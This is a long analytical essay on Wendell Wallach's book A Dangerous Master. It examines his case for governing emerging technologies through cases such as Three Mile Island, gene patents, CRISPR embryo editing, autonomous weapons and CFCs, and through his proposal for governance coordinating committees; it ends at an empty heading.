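# Wendell Wallach's A Dangerous Master (2015): its case for keeping emerging technology under control

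## What does A Dangerous Master argue, and why does it expect more technological disasters?

*A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control* is a book for general readers about the risks of emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, robotics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering (the use of technology to counter climate change). Basic Books published it in June 2015, and Sentient Publications reissued it in 2024. Its author, Wendell Wallach, is an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. By 2016 he had chaired the centre's working group on technology and ethics for ten years. He and the philosopher Colin Allen had earlier written *Moral Machines*, about whether engineers could make computers and robots sensitive to moral considerations.

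The book's title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s: "Technology is a good servant, but a dangerous master." In the talk that launched the book at the Carnegie Council in New York, also titled *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) used the self-driving car as a metaphor for the danger, saying that technology is moving into the driver's seat as the main determinant of humanity's future.

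He wrote for people outside the field. In the new preface to *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) said he was guided by one question, which was what readers need to know to join the debates about technologies now in development. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), he described his reader as an ordinary intelligent person who already knows a little science. He considered the decisions too important to leave to policymakers, who he thought were often among the worst informed, or to researchers excited about their own work.

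Wallach's *A Dangerous Master* (2015) has fifteen chapters. The early ones discuss risk in general, with one chapter on a prediction and others on complexity, the pace of change and trade-offs. The middle chapters cover engineered organisms, the human genome and human enhancement, and the last of them is called "Pathologizing human nature". After a chapter on what drives innovation, Wallach discusses remedies: restraints on autonomous weapons, engineering for responsibility, and tools for governance.

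Wallach sees this as urgent because of what he calls the "techstorm", an outpouring of discoveries and tools so fast that it may do harm. He told the launch audience that showers are good for spring flowers, but an incessant downpour can be destructive. *Surviving the Techstorm*, Eleonore Pauwels's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights his comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Steam power and cheaper iron eventually brought great benefits, but only after a period of child labour, unsafe workplaces and misery for much of the workforce.

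### The prediction

At the launch, Wallach predicted that the harms new technologies make possible would "increase dramatically over the next 20 years", or by 2035. He meant economic and public health crises, environmental damage, social upheaval and personal tragedies. He said he hoped the forecast would provoke the action that would prove it wrong. He gave no baseline or figure for the increase in the talk, so anyone scoring the prediction has to decide what "dramatically" means.

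Wallach's precedents were thalidomide, the Bhopal chemical disaster, Chernobyl, Fukushima, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the financial crisis that grew out of derivatives trading. He expected more such events for three reasons: people increasingly rely on complex systems they poorly understand, innovation is accelerating while oversight lags, and each new technology brings its own dangers.

### How complex systems fail

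Wallach worries most about complex adaptive systems, such as organisms and financial markets, in which many interacting parts adjust to one another. Such systems have emergent properties, which none of the parts has alone. Consciousness, for example, is a property of a brain but not of any single nerve cell. Complex adaptive systems also have tipping points, at which a system under pressure reorganises itself into a different form. They sit inside one another and are linked by feedback loops, so trouble in one can spread to the next.

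In *Complexity and Governance*, a conference abstract written the year before the book appeared, Wallach (2014) listed five ways in which complex systems turn disastrous. He repeated the list with examples at the book's launch. People may be incompetent or do wrong, as in the Gulf oil spill. The design may be flawed, as at Chernobyl. "Normal accidents", the organisational theorist Charles Perrow's term, happen even though nobody has done anything wrong. Managers may underestimate a risk and fail to plan for an event they knew was possible but thought improbable. The fifth category is "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for high-impact events that nobody foresaw. Wallach put the derivatives crisis in both of the last two categories, since financiers could have asked what would happen if the property market fell.

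Speed makes improbable events matter more. Wallach pointed out that thousands or even millions of events can occur in a computer every second. If a fault occurs once in a billion operations and a system performs a million operations a second, the fault will occur about every seventeen minutes.

### Three Mile Island

Wallach's example of a normal accident is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. By his account, three components failed simultaneously. The engineers had considered backups for each one but never that combination, and to catch it they would have had to check countless others, perhaps as many as there are grains of sand on the country's beaches. The comparison exaggerates, but the number of combinations is very large. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible triples.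 With 10,000 components, there are about 167 billion triples. Accounting for the order in which the parts fail and what the plant is doing at the time would raise these numbers further.

He did not name the three components in the talk. The most likely candidates are the main water supply to the steam generators, its backup, and a relief valve. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps feeding the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, stopped at about four in the morning. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. The backup pumps started, but no water got through because workers had failed to reopen the valves after a test a few days earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. The relief valve opened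 to lower it and then stuck open, but control-room instruments indicated that it had closed.

Cooling water was escaping as steam without the operators knowing. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it by the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, where the water was high. Fearing that the tank would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

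People did make mistakes at Three Mile Island. The NRC blames a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors, and the National Academies also faulted a regulatory process that had lulled the plant's management into neglecting its responsibilities. Perrow's definition of a normal accident is looser than Wallach's. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) expected each one to involve some operator error, though often one that nobody recognises as an error until the logic of the accident is clear. He called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the system itself, whose parts interact in ways that nobody anticipates and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one quickly reaches the rest. He concluded that no amount of training or better design could have prevented Three Mile Island.

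Yet Perrow also describes a warning that makes the conclusion harder to accept. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve of the same type failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. Colleagues misread the memo, passed it on or gave it low priority, and the company sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission on the accident saw this as a failure of communication. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, because utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year at the time.

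Perrow has a point about the volume of reports, but Davis-Besse weakens Three Mile Island as an example. Nobody had to search 166 million triples to find the dangerous sequence, because most of it had already occurred at another plant. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) compares Perrow's view that some major accidents are inevitable for technological reasons with a rival explanation. If human error and bad design, two of the causes Wallach lists, partly explain the accident, then better oversight could have helped. That explanation fits his practical proposals better than his talk of unforeseeable combinations does.

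Later events support the same conclusion. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, control-room instruments, plant design and inspection. Perrow had expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents within five years, but the NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Investigators found no detectable effects on health from it. The two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

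Wallach's claim about prevention was more modest than Perrow's. In his 2014 abstract, Wallach wrote that better regulation, modular designs that decouple subsystems, and siting dangerous plants far from homes could stop some disasters, but certainly not all. Perrow warned in *Normal Accidents*, the 1984 book that made the term famous, that safety measures make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

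### Innovation that outruns oversight

The second reason the book expects more disasters is the pacing problem, the delay between the arrival of a technology and the laws and oversight meant to keep it safe. Wallach divides oversight into hard governance (laws, regulations and the agencies that enforce them) and soft governance (industry standards, professional codes of conduct, insurance terms and similar measures). Soft governance is quicker to adopt but harder to enforce.

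Wallach used small drones as an example of the lag in regulation in an interview with the news site Mic, *If You Don't Fear a Robot Takeover*. He said the American aviation regulator used a challenge over privacy as an excuse to do nothing. Congress then ordered it to write rules, which came slowly, and the proposed terms angered companies that wanted to make deliveries, such as Amazon, which contested them. Meanwhile, a drone had come down on the White House lawn. When asked who was in charge of technology overall, Wallach said nobody was. In the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), he added that regulation also lags because legislators who try to rein in a technology are told that they do not understand it and will damage innovation.

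None of this requires technology to advance exponentially, because the gap widens whenever new uses arrive faster than rules for them. Wallach doubted the more extravagant forecasts, including those of human-level AI. In his 2014 abstract he expected the complexity of the brain and of gene expression to frustrate easy progress in fields such as personalised medicine. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, argued in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), a review for the Technology Liberation Front, that a rigid belief in the pacing problem is a form of technological determinism, since it treats the speed of change almost as a force of nature. The label fits Wallach badly, because he thinks societies can still change a technology's course at certain moments, which he calls inflection points, and he urges them throughout the book to do so.

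Thierer and Wallach disagree about what to do before rules exist. The precautionary principle requires developers to show that they can manage a suspected danger before they go ahead. Wallach described the European Union as having codified this principle, though it applies it unevenly. Thierer defends the opposite approach, permissionless innovation, in a book of that name. It allows new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and deals with problems as they appear. Wallach faulted the American habit of waiting for a cataclysm before acting, but he told Mic that "we don't have to go that far," referring to the precautionary principle. He also concedes in *A Dangerous Master*, as Thierer notes, that precaution can delay beneficial research and put a country at a competitive disadvantage.

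### Many technologies, many dangers

Wallach's remaining reason for expecting more disasters is the variety of things that can go wrong. A terrorist, or a careless teenager with a home laboratory, might create a new pathogen. States might attack one another's computers. Robots might displace workers faster than economies can absorb them, and schemes to cool the planet might disturb weather patterns or set governments against each other. Other harms are less dramatic. He told the launch audience that American health care costs were rising by 6 to 8 per cent a year, despite decades of promises that technology would lower them, and that most analysts attributed at least half of the rise to medical technology.

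Small risks from many technologies can add up to a large one. If, for illustration, ten fields each carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10 per cent in any given year and about 87 per cent over twenty years. But this calculation includes only the dangers that technologies add, and anyone forecasting a rise in overall harm also has to account for the dangers they remove.

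### A "humanly manageable pace"

Wallach proposes keeping the adoption of technology to what he calls a "humanly manageable pace". Pauwels explains this as a pace at which individuals, institutions and governments can still make informed decisions, and she stresses that he does not want to stifle innovation. He told the launch audience that development can stagnate as well as overheat, and that "we want to stimulate development" where it stagnates or where the benefits are truly within reach. He thinks law, ethics and public policy should speed development up or slow it down as needed.

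Thierer thought A Dangerous Master was the most thoughtful book of technology criticism he had read in years, but he considered its case for slowing down the weakest part. He singled out a sentence on page 263, in which Wallach writes that the accelerating pace "undermines the quality of each of our lives". Thierer wrote that Wallach treats this claim as a truism and offers little evidence for it. He added that delay also harms people, because it holds back innovations that would improve their lives.

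Thierer is right about that sentence, and the argument from complexity does not support it. Normal accidents and black swans are rare, and their possibility is not evidence that most people's lives are getting worse. The Industrial Revolution is better evidence, because its harm was widespread and lasted for decades before institutions caught up. But it is one case, and its long-run results favour Thierer's view. Ronald Bailey, in a hostile review for Reason, *Riding the Techstorm*, pointed out that people in modern societies live much longer and healthier lives than their ancestors did because inventors were free to take risks with electricity, vaccines, cars and other technologies.

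Complexity does support the narrower claim that unforeseen failures can do more harm when people adopt a technology faster than they gain experience operating it. Thierer's preferred method, trial and error, depends on noticing and correcting failures before too many people rely on the technology. Long-run averages like Bailey's offer limited reassurance, because life expectancy can rise even as the risk of a rare catastrophe grows.

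Slowness alone, however, would not have prevented Three Mile Island. The industry had eighteen months between the Davis-Besse accident and the meltdown, and did not use them. If Wallach is right about how many combinations of failures are possible, a committee reviewing the reactor in advance could not have listed them all either. His argument is therefore a reason not to be confident in advance review, as well as a reason not to rush. It gives more support to another proposal he lists in the conference abstract *A Comprehensive Set of Approaches to Maintain Control of Emerging Technologies*, which is to decouple critical infrastructure from overly complex systems so that an unforeseen failure does less damage.

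## What are inflection points, and can they be recognised in time?

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a problem with controlling technology. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and daily life that control is extremely difficult. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains this "Collingridge dilemma". Harm is hard to predict because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after companies have built it into products and people have adjusted their lives to it. By then, those companies and users have an interest in keeping it and will resist regulation.

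At the launch of his book, Wallach rejected the dilemma's "simplistic binary logic", by which people must act either in ignorance or too late. He argued that every technology has inflection points, periods when a small change can lead to a very different outcome. The book therefore calls for more "upstream governance", shaping a technology while people are designing or introducing it, before it is entrenched.

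This is a little unfair to Collingridge, who did not say that late control was impossible and spent much of his book on ways to keep technologies easy to change. A window exists if people learn enough about a harm to act on it before the technology becomes too entrenched to change. Research can help people learn about the harm sooner, and designs that are easy to reverse can delay entrenchment.

Parson's review of about forty years of regulation supports Wallach on the general point. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel or leaving toxic waste, so regulators can predict much of that harm. Control can also become easier with time, as pollution grows harder to ignore and engineers show they can reduce it. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, yet Parson counts the safety of civilian reactors as a success. Parson finds the dilemma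 harder to escape when scientists discover a new way for an existing product to do harm, or when the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile technology.

### What Wallach means by the term

Wallach uses "inflection point" in different ways. In his 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, he used it for a whole era, saying he had been among the first to notice that humanity was entering an inflection point at which emerging technologies would radically alter the course of history. In the launch talk, he applied it to genomics as a field, and moments later to a single court case.

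More often, Wallach means a window for action. Eleonore Pauwels, reviewing the book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds "secondary" inflection points, which are later adjustments to the pace of a field's research. Adam Thierer, in his review for the Technology Liberation Front, takes the term to mean the moment when a technology reaches critical mass or begins to transform society, and he writes that Wallach hopes to gain control before then. On that reading, the inflection point is roughly when Wallach's window closes.

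The mathematical meaning is closer to Thierer's. An inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. If adoption follows the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the inflection point comes when half of the eventual users already have the technology, which is far too late for upstream governance.

Wallach's argument requires an inflection point to be a limited window for action before a technology is entrenched. If it is an era lasting decades, nobody faces a deadline or a decision. Later adjustments may be useful, but they don't answer Collingridge's question of whether people can make good decisions about a technology before it is entrenched. To answer it, Wallach has to show that people could have recognised the window at the time, and that acting then worked better than acting later would have.

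### The gene-patent ruling

One of Wallach's examples of a window of opportunity that somebody used is the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*. Myriad, a Utah company, had located two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It held patents on the isolated genes and used them to stop other American laboratories from selling tests for these mutations. The Court ruled unanimously that a stretch of natural DNA is a product of nature, and that separating it from the rest of the genome does not make it an invention.

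Wallach summed up the decision by saying that human genes could not be patented. That is right about natural genes, but the Court allowed patents on complementary DNA, which laboratories make by copying a gene's RNA message and which lacks the non-coding stretches found in most natural genes. The Court also did not rule on methods of working with genes, new applications of knowledge about them, or DNA whose sequence someone has altered.

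He also said that, at the time, people believed 44 per cent of human genes had already been patented. He gave no source, and the best-known counts are lower. Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray found 4,382 of 23,688 known genes, about 18 per cent, in the claims of US patents in a 2005 Science paper. Jeffrey Rosenfeld and Christopher Mason put the share at 41 per cent in Genome Medicine in 2013, a few months before the ruling. Wallach's number is close to theirs, but the legal scholar Christopher Holman had already objected that such counts exaggerate. A patent can mention a gene's sequence in its claims without giving its owner control over every use of the gene. Wallach's figure is therefore best read as a high estimate of the share of genes that appeared in patent claims, not the share that companies owned.

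Within a day of the decision, rival laboratories announced their own BRCA tests, one of them for $995, when Myriad was charging more than $3,000. Pauwels thought the ruling had removed a major barrier to medical research, though she called it only a first step.

The case is, however, a weak example of upstream governance. The US patent office had been granting patents on isolated genes since the 1980s, so the Court was undoing a practice that an industry had relied on for about thirty years. The case shows that a body with enough authority can reverse an entrenched rule. That is evidence against the pessimistic half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it does not show that anyone recognised an early chance to act. The rule was also unusually easy to reverse, because it existed only in law and nobody had to replace any equipment.

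### Edited embryos

CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, is a better test, because scientists recognised the danger early. Changes made to an embryo can pass to all its descendants. In March 2015, three months before Wallach's book came out, one group of scientists, writing in Nature, called on researchers to stop editing human embryos altogether. Another group, including the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, argued in Science against using the technique to make babies until society had discussed it, but did not oppose laboratory research.

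Wallach told his launch audience that China had responded by announcing it had already begun such work, on liver tissue. He was probably thinking of a paper that a team in Guangzhou published that April. If so, he had the details wrong. The team had edited human embryos, chosen because they could not develop into babies, and had targeted the gene behind beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors could already safely prevent infection through the father's sperm. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

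The window was therefore visible more than three years before the first births, and the warnings did not prevent them. Parson, writing before the births, thought that governments could control risky research fairly well, because they fund much of it and because researchers belong to small networks where everyone knows each other. He worried about the tools spreading, since basic CRISPR kits already cost about $200. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised his own money and deliberately evaded supervision, so the usual controls did little to restrain him.

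The rules are now stricter in some places. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison. In the United States, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration in December 2015 from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and has repeatedly renewed the measure. This amounts to a ban, but it lapses if Congress leaves it out of a spending bill. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

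Shelton (2016), in *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, quotes Wallach as saying that windows "open and close very quickly", but the window for embryo editing did not close quickly. In 2025, ten years after the first calls for a moratorium, three organisations in the field of cell and gene therapy asked for one lasting ten years. The same year the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could make embryo editing safe. The early warnings and the laws that followed probably helped keep the window open by discouraging companies from building a business they would then have defended. This supports Wallach's case for acting early better than the gene-patent ruling does. Yet in the new preface to the book, dated November 2023, Wallach discusses the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and does not mention the edited children.

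### Autonomous weapons

Wallach campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets without a human directly involved in the decision. In *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), he argued that such decisions are *malum in se*, or wrong in themselves, and compared them to rape and the use of biological weapons. At the book's launch, he added slavery, which people accepted for thousands of years, as evidence that humanity can come to recognise other acts as wrong in themselves.

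His first reason was that machines lack the discrimination, empathy and judgement needed to tell civilians from fighters and to weigh civilian deaths against a military goal. His second was that they cannot be held responsible for what they do. But an act that is wrong only because machines do it badly is not wrong in itself, since it would become acceptable if machines improved. The roboticist Ronald Arkin claims that machines can improve, and that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who often break them or cover for comrades who do. Wallach thought Arkin a little naive and said that such robots would be usable only in very tightly constrained circumstances. That reply may be correct, but it concerns what machines can do, so it does not show that the act is wrong in itself.

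Responsibility is therefore the better basis for his principle, because it does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. One objection is that the commander who sends the weapon out can still answer for it. Wallach worries that this becomes less convincing as the weapon's behaviour becomes harder to predict, because the commander may not have intended or foreseen the attack.

Wallach had practical doubts about a conventional arms-control treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely operated one may be a few lines of code, or a switch that someone installs after the inspectors have left. He therefore preferred to establish a moral principle first, largely through human rights councils. He also wanted the US president to issue an executive order declaring that attacks by fully autonomous weapons already violate the law of war. He expected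 NATO to follow, and then other countries.

A declaration of this kind avoids the problem of inspection only by giving up on verification. It might shame a government that openly used such weapons, but it would not expose secret use. An executive order is also fragile. Wallach himself said in 2024, about President Biden's AI policies, that presidential initiatives could disappear as soon as a different president took office. He had addressed his own proposal to President Obama, who never signed such an order.

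The diplomatic talks have moved slowly since they began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13* (Howard, 2021), a set of teaching slides on the book, describes a shift in the debate from a ban to "meaningful human control". Wallach had used that phrase approvingly at the launch, but in a speech in the Netherlands eight years later he concluded that meaningful human control of these weapons "appears impossible" (*Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, Wallach, 2023). If he is right, a treaty that requires it would amount to a ban.

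In November 2026 the convention's members met to decide what to do next. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the convention's 128 countries would keep talking until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from both the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding.

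It is hard to say whether this window is still open. In 2013 Wallach wrote that the inflection point "exists now" and would disappear once many arms manufacturers and countries saw a short-term advantage in such weapons. In 2016 he told Shelton that the opportunity would be lost unless an international ban came soon. Ten years later there is no ban, and the resistance of two leading arms producers suggests that his 2013 condition has largely been met. But the 98 countries could still negotiate among themselves. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. The resulting treaty reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

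### The ozone layer

Ronald Bailey objects in Reason that nobody can use a window to prevent a harm that nobody foresees. His example, taken from Wallach's book, is the damage that spray-can propellants did to the ozone layer. He argues that no oversight committee would have blocked the chemicals in advance, because no one knew of the problem. Governments banned them by treaty once the harm was known, which in his view shows that progress comes by trial and error.

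Bailey calls the chemicals hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), but they were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The chlorine in CFCs destroys ozone. HFCs contain no chlorine, and industry adopted them as substitutes. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use too.

He is right about the early decades. Chemists developed CFCs for refrigerators around 1930, when nobody had reason to suspect that they would harm the upper atmosphere. According to the review in Publishers Weekly, Wallach accepts the general point, noting that nobody immediately understood the dangers of X-rays or asbestos either. A committee reviewing CFCs in 1930 would almost certainly have approved them with enthusiasm, since they replaced toxic and flammable gases.

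What happened later fits trial and error less well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn in Nature that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays; Sweden announces a ban |
| 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs |

The United States banned CFC aerosols seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Regulators acted as a precaution, on a chemical theory supported by laboratory work and measurements of the gases in the air, although CFCs had already been on the market for more than forty years. Even when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still establishing that CFCs had caused the hole.

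The ozone case therefore refutes the idea that a committee can screen out every danger before a technology spreads. It also shows that a window for action can open later, as it did in 1974 with the discovery of how CFCs could do harm. CFCs were already entrenched, but spray cans had cheap alternatives, and manufacturers later found substitutes for other uses. This is a problem for Wallach's picture of small, early adjustments, since the opportunity came late and the eventual adjustment was large. An organisation that watched for such discoveries could not have helped in the first four decades, but it might have shortened the nine years between the aerosol ban and the treaty, when CFCs remained in wide use in refrigeration and foam.

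Luck played a part too. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, he said, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. The damage might then have come before the warning. Parson similarly cautions that late regulation in general works only where natural conditions allow enough time for it.

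### Is there a test for an open window?

Wallach does not offer a test for recognising inflection points. In the conference abstract he wrote shortly before the book appeared, he said that society should recognise them and act before they disappear, and should monitor when a technology is about to cross a major threshold, but he did not say how to identify either. On page 72 of the book, in a passage Thierer quotes, he concedes that it is difficult to recognise when to introduce controls and how strict to make them. Thierer complained that the book has no clear test for when precaution is justified, and suggested reserving it for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a harm had to meet all of those conditions, Thierer's rule would have excluded the 1978 aerosol ban, because the damage was then neither certain nor immediate.

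Wallach comes closest to a test in his 2013 remark that the window for controlling autonomous weapons would close once enough countries and manufacturers saw an advantage in them. Observers can roughly check this by looking at budgets, purchases and UN votes. But these show when a window is closing, and by the time the evidence is clear, the opponents of a ban are already strong. The ozone and embryo cases suggest that a better sign is a specific, credible account of how a technology could do harm, published while alternatives still exist or before anyone depends on the technology. This sign shows when a window has opened. It would have identified 1974 and March 2015 at the time, but it would not help with a harm that no scientist has yet described.

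## How would the book have technology overseen?

Wallach's remedies begin with the engineers who design a technology, because they can change it before anyone depends on it. He writes in *A Dangerous Master* that embedding shared values in a design "can ease the need for major course adjustments" later (p. 261, quoted in Thierer's Technology Liberation Front review). For problems that design cannot solve, he proposes a governance coordinating committee (GCC) for each technology, an idea he developed with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University.

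### Responsibility as a design requirement

Wallach wants engineers to treat responsibility as a design requirement, alongside safety and cost. He thinks someone should be answerable for whatever a system does. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) warn that autonomous systems threaten the principle that a person or company is liable for harm done by a device they deploy. They argue that if societies insist on this principle and courts enforce it, manufacturers will avoid AI systems and robots whose safety they cannot guarantee.

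That prediction is too strong. A liable company may buy insurance or treat damages as a cost of doing business, as carmakers do. Liability does give it a reason to spend more on safety, but that pressure comes from the law, not the design.

Wallach and Marchant would also put ethicists and social theorists on design teams to help engineers see how a system might affect society. The team might then choose a different platform or component. Such advice is easy to follow at this stage, but a company can also easily ignore it, since an ethicist on its payroll can rarely stop a product.

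Wallach also proposes building systems with a way to disable them. This works only if a system is safe once it stops. At Three Mile Island, radioactive decay kept heating the fuel after the reactor had shut down.

His most ambitious measure is to make machines sensitive to moral considerations, the subject of his earlier book *Moral Machines*. In the 2024 Carnegie Council interview he used Isaac Asimov's robot stories to explain why simple rules are not enough. A robot ordered to prevent harm has to understand that a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier is there to help. Wallach said that large language models had so far shown mixed results on basic ethical decisions, and that a person should review them. He also recalled that at three workshops he had held with Marchant and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, the computer scientists who attended tended to look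 for technical solutions, while the philosophers thought that people would have to manage much of the problem socially.

All these measures assume that designers know which values to build in. The OECD (2023) found growing support among democracies for embedding "shared values" in technology, but no settled view of how to do it. Thierer doubts that people share the values, since some want strict privacy online and others enjoy sharing nearly everything. Wallach and Marchant accept that some questions have no right answer, such as what a self-driving car should do when every option will kill someone, but argue that a society can still reflect on them and set a norm for manufacturers. Somebody has to organise that reflection, and a GCC could do so.

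### What a committee would do

In *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Marchant and Wallach (2013) summed up the committee's work as monitoring, managing and modulating a technology. They gave their fullest account in a 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Coordinating Technology Governance*, where they compared the committee to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together.

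Wallach and Gary Marchant had seen the need for a governance coordinating committee in nanotechnology. During the 2000s, federal agencies, universities, companies, campaign groups and standards bodies worked on its risks and produced more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes. Nobody reconciled these schemes with one another or with the law.

In the book's plan, "accomplished elders" who are already widely respected would lead the committees. The 2015 article suggests retired leaders from industry, government, the military or academia. Each committee would have a staff, and probably a steering group with members from government, industry, campaign groups, the sciences and the public. Hundreds of organisations might join its discussions without having to agree.

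The staff would collect the existing rules, codes and proposals for the technology, along with published research on its effects. They would look for overlaps, contradictions and gaps, concentrating on gaps that pose serious risks. They would also report when the technology was about to cross an important threshold, so that journalists and the public could tell an imminent danger from a speculative one. In 2018 Wallach and Marchant added that a committee could score governance programmes on whether they met their own goals.

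Modulating means speeding a field up as well as slowing it down. A committee might help coordinate research funding, or bring together companies whose overlapping patents block one another's work. It might also advise dealing with a problem before products reach the market. A council of representatives from the GCCs would compare their results and look for dangers that arise where technologies combine.

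When the staff find a gap, the committee must first look for a remedy in soft governance, and may turn to law only if softer measures are insufficient or impossible to put in place. The 2018 paper adds an earlier step, asking whether engineers or a change in social norms could solve the problem. Marchant and Wallach think this order gives the committee bargaining power. The committee can tell an industry that the alternative to regulating itself is a more bureaucratic law, and tell legislators that it has already tried everything else.

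But the threat of legislation depends on the legislature's readiness to act. Marchant and Wallach propose the committee because governments are slow, and companies know it. Thierer complained that the book gives no good standard for choosing between hard and soft governance. Trying voluntary codes before laws partly answers him, but it leaves open how badly a code must fail, or for how long, before the committee asks for a law.

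### A committee for drones

Marchant and Wallach's example is a committee for civilian drones in American airspace. It would point out the issues and costs that the Federal Aviation Administration was not going to address. Then it would consult industry, legislatures and advocacy groups on how to oversee privacy and surveillance and how to pay for that oversight.

The drone example ends there, but the order in which the committee would try its options suggests how it might continue. The committee could first ask manufacturers to make each drone broadcast its operator's identity. If that did not protect people's privacy, it could negotiate a code on filming and storing images, with a fee from manufacturers to pay for inspections. It would ask for a privacy law only if operators ignored the code or refused to sign it.

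Part of this happened without a GCC. In 2015 President Obama told an agency of the Commerce Department to bring companies and campaigners together, and in May 2016 participants agreed on voluntary best practices for drone privacy. Thierer had cited that agency's work on other technologies as an existing "quasi-GCC model", and the drone talks support his point. But the talks did not produce a body to check compliance or a way to pay for one, both of which a GCC was supposed to arrange.

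### Precedents and open questions

The closest precedent that Marchant and Wallach found was the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON). It held meetings for all sides, kept a database of studies on the risks of nanomaterials, and ran a wiki on how to handle them safely. Its main income was an annual fee of $50,000 from each industry member, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. ICON concentrated on science and risk management, whereas a GCC would pay more attention to rules and codes. ICON was no longer active by 2015.

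Two other projects identified gaps in regulation and gave opposing sides a place to meet. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology ran from 2001 to 2007, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies from 2005 to 2011. A GCC might need to last much longer than six years, since more than forty years passed before the warning about CFCs.

Marchant and Wallach also compare the GCC with the committees of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Such a committee brings together 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the issue, meets partly in private for a year or two, and writes a consensus report. A GCC would instead work in the open with the interested parties. That should make it better at airing political disagreements but probably worse at settling scientific ones.

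They leave the hardest practical questions open:

- where a committee's authority would come from
- who would choose its members and staff
- who would pay for it
- to whom it would answer, and whether it should be public, private or both

They suggest that funding could come from legislation, a foundation, or a mix of sources like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly. They advise against relying on industry alone. They also admit that a committee needs both credibility and influence, and that each depends on the other.

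In their 2013 slides, they asked whether the whole idea was "hopelessly naive". Two years later they answered that governments can carry out complicated solutions once they fully recognise a need, but conceded that this too often happens only after a tragedy. That is a weak defence of a committee meant to prevent tragedies.

### Gatekeepers, rivals and capture

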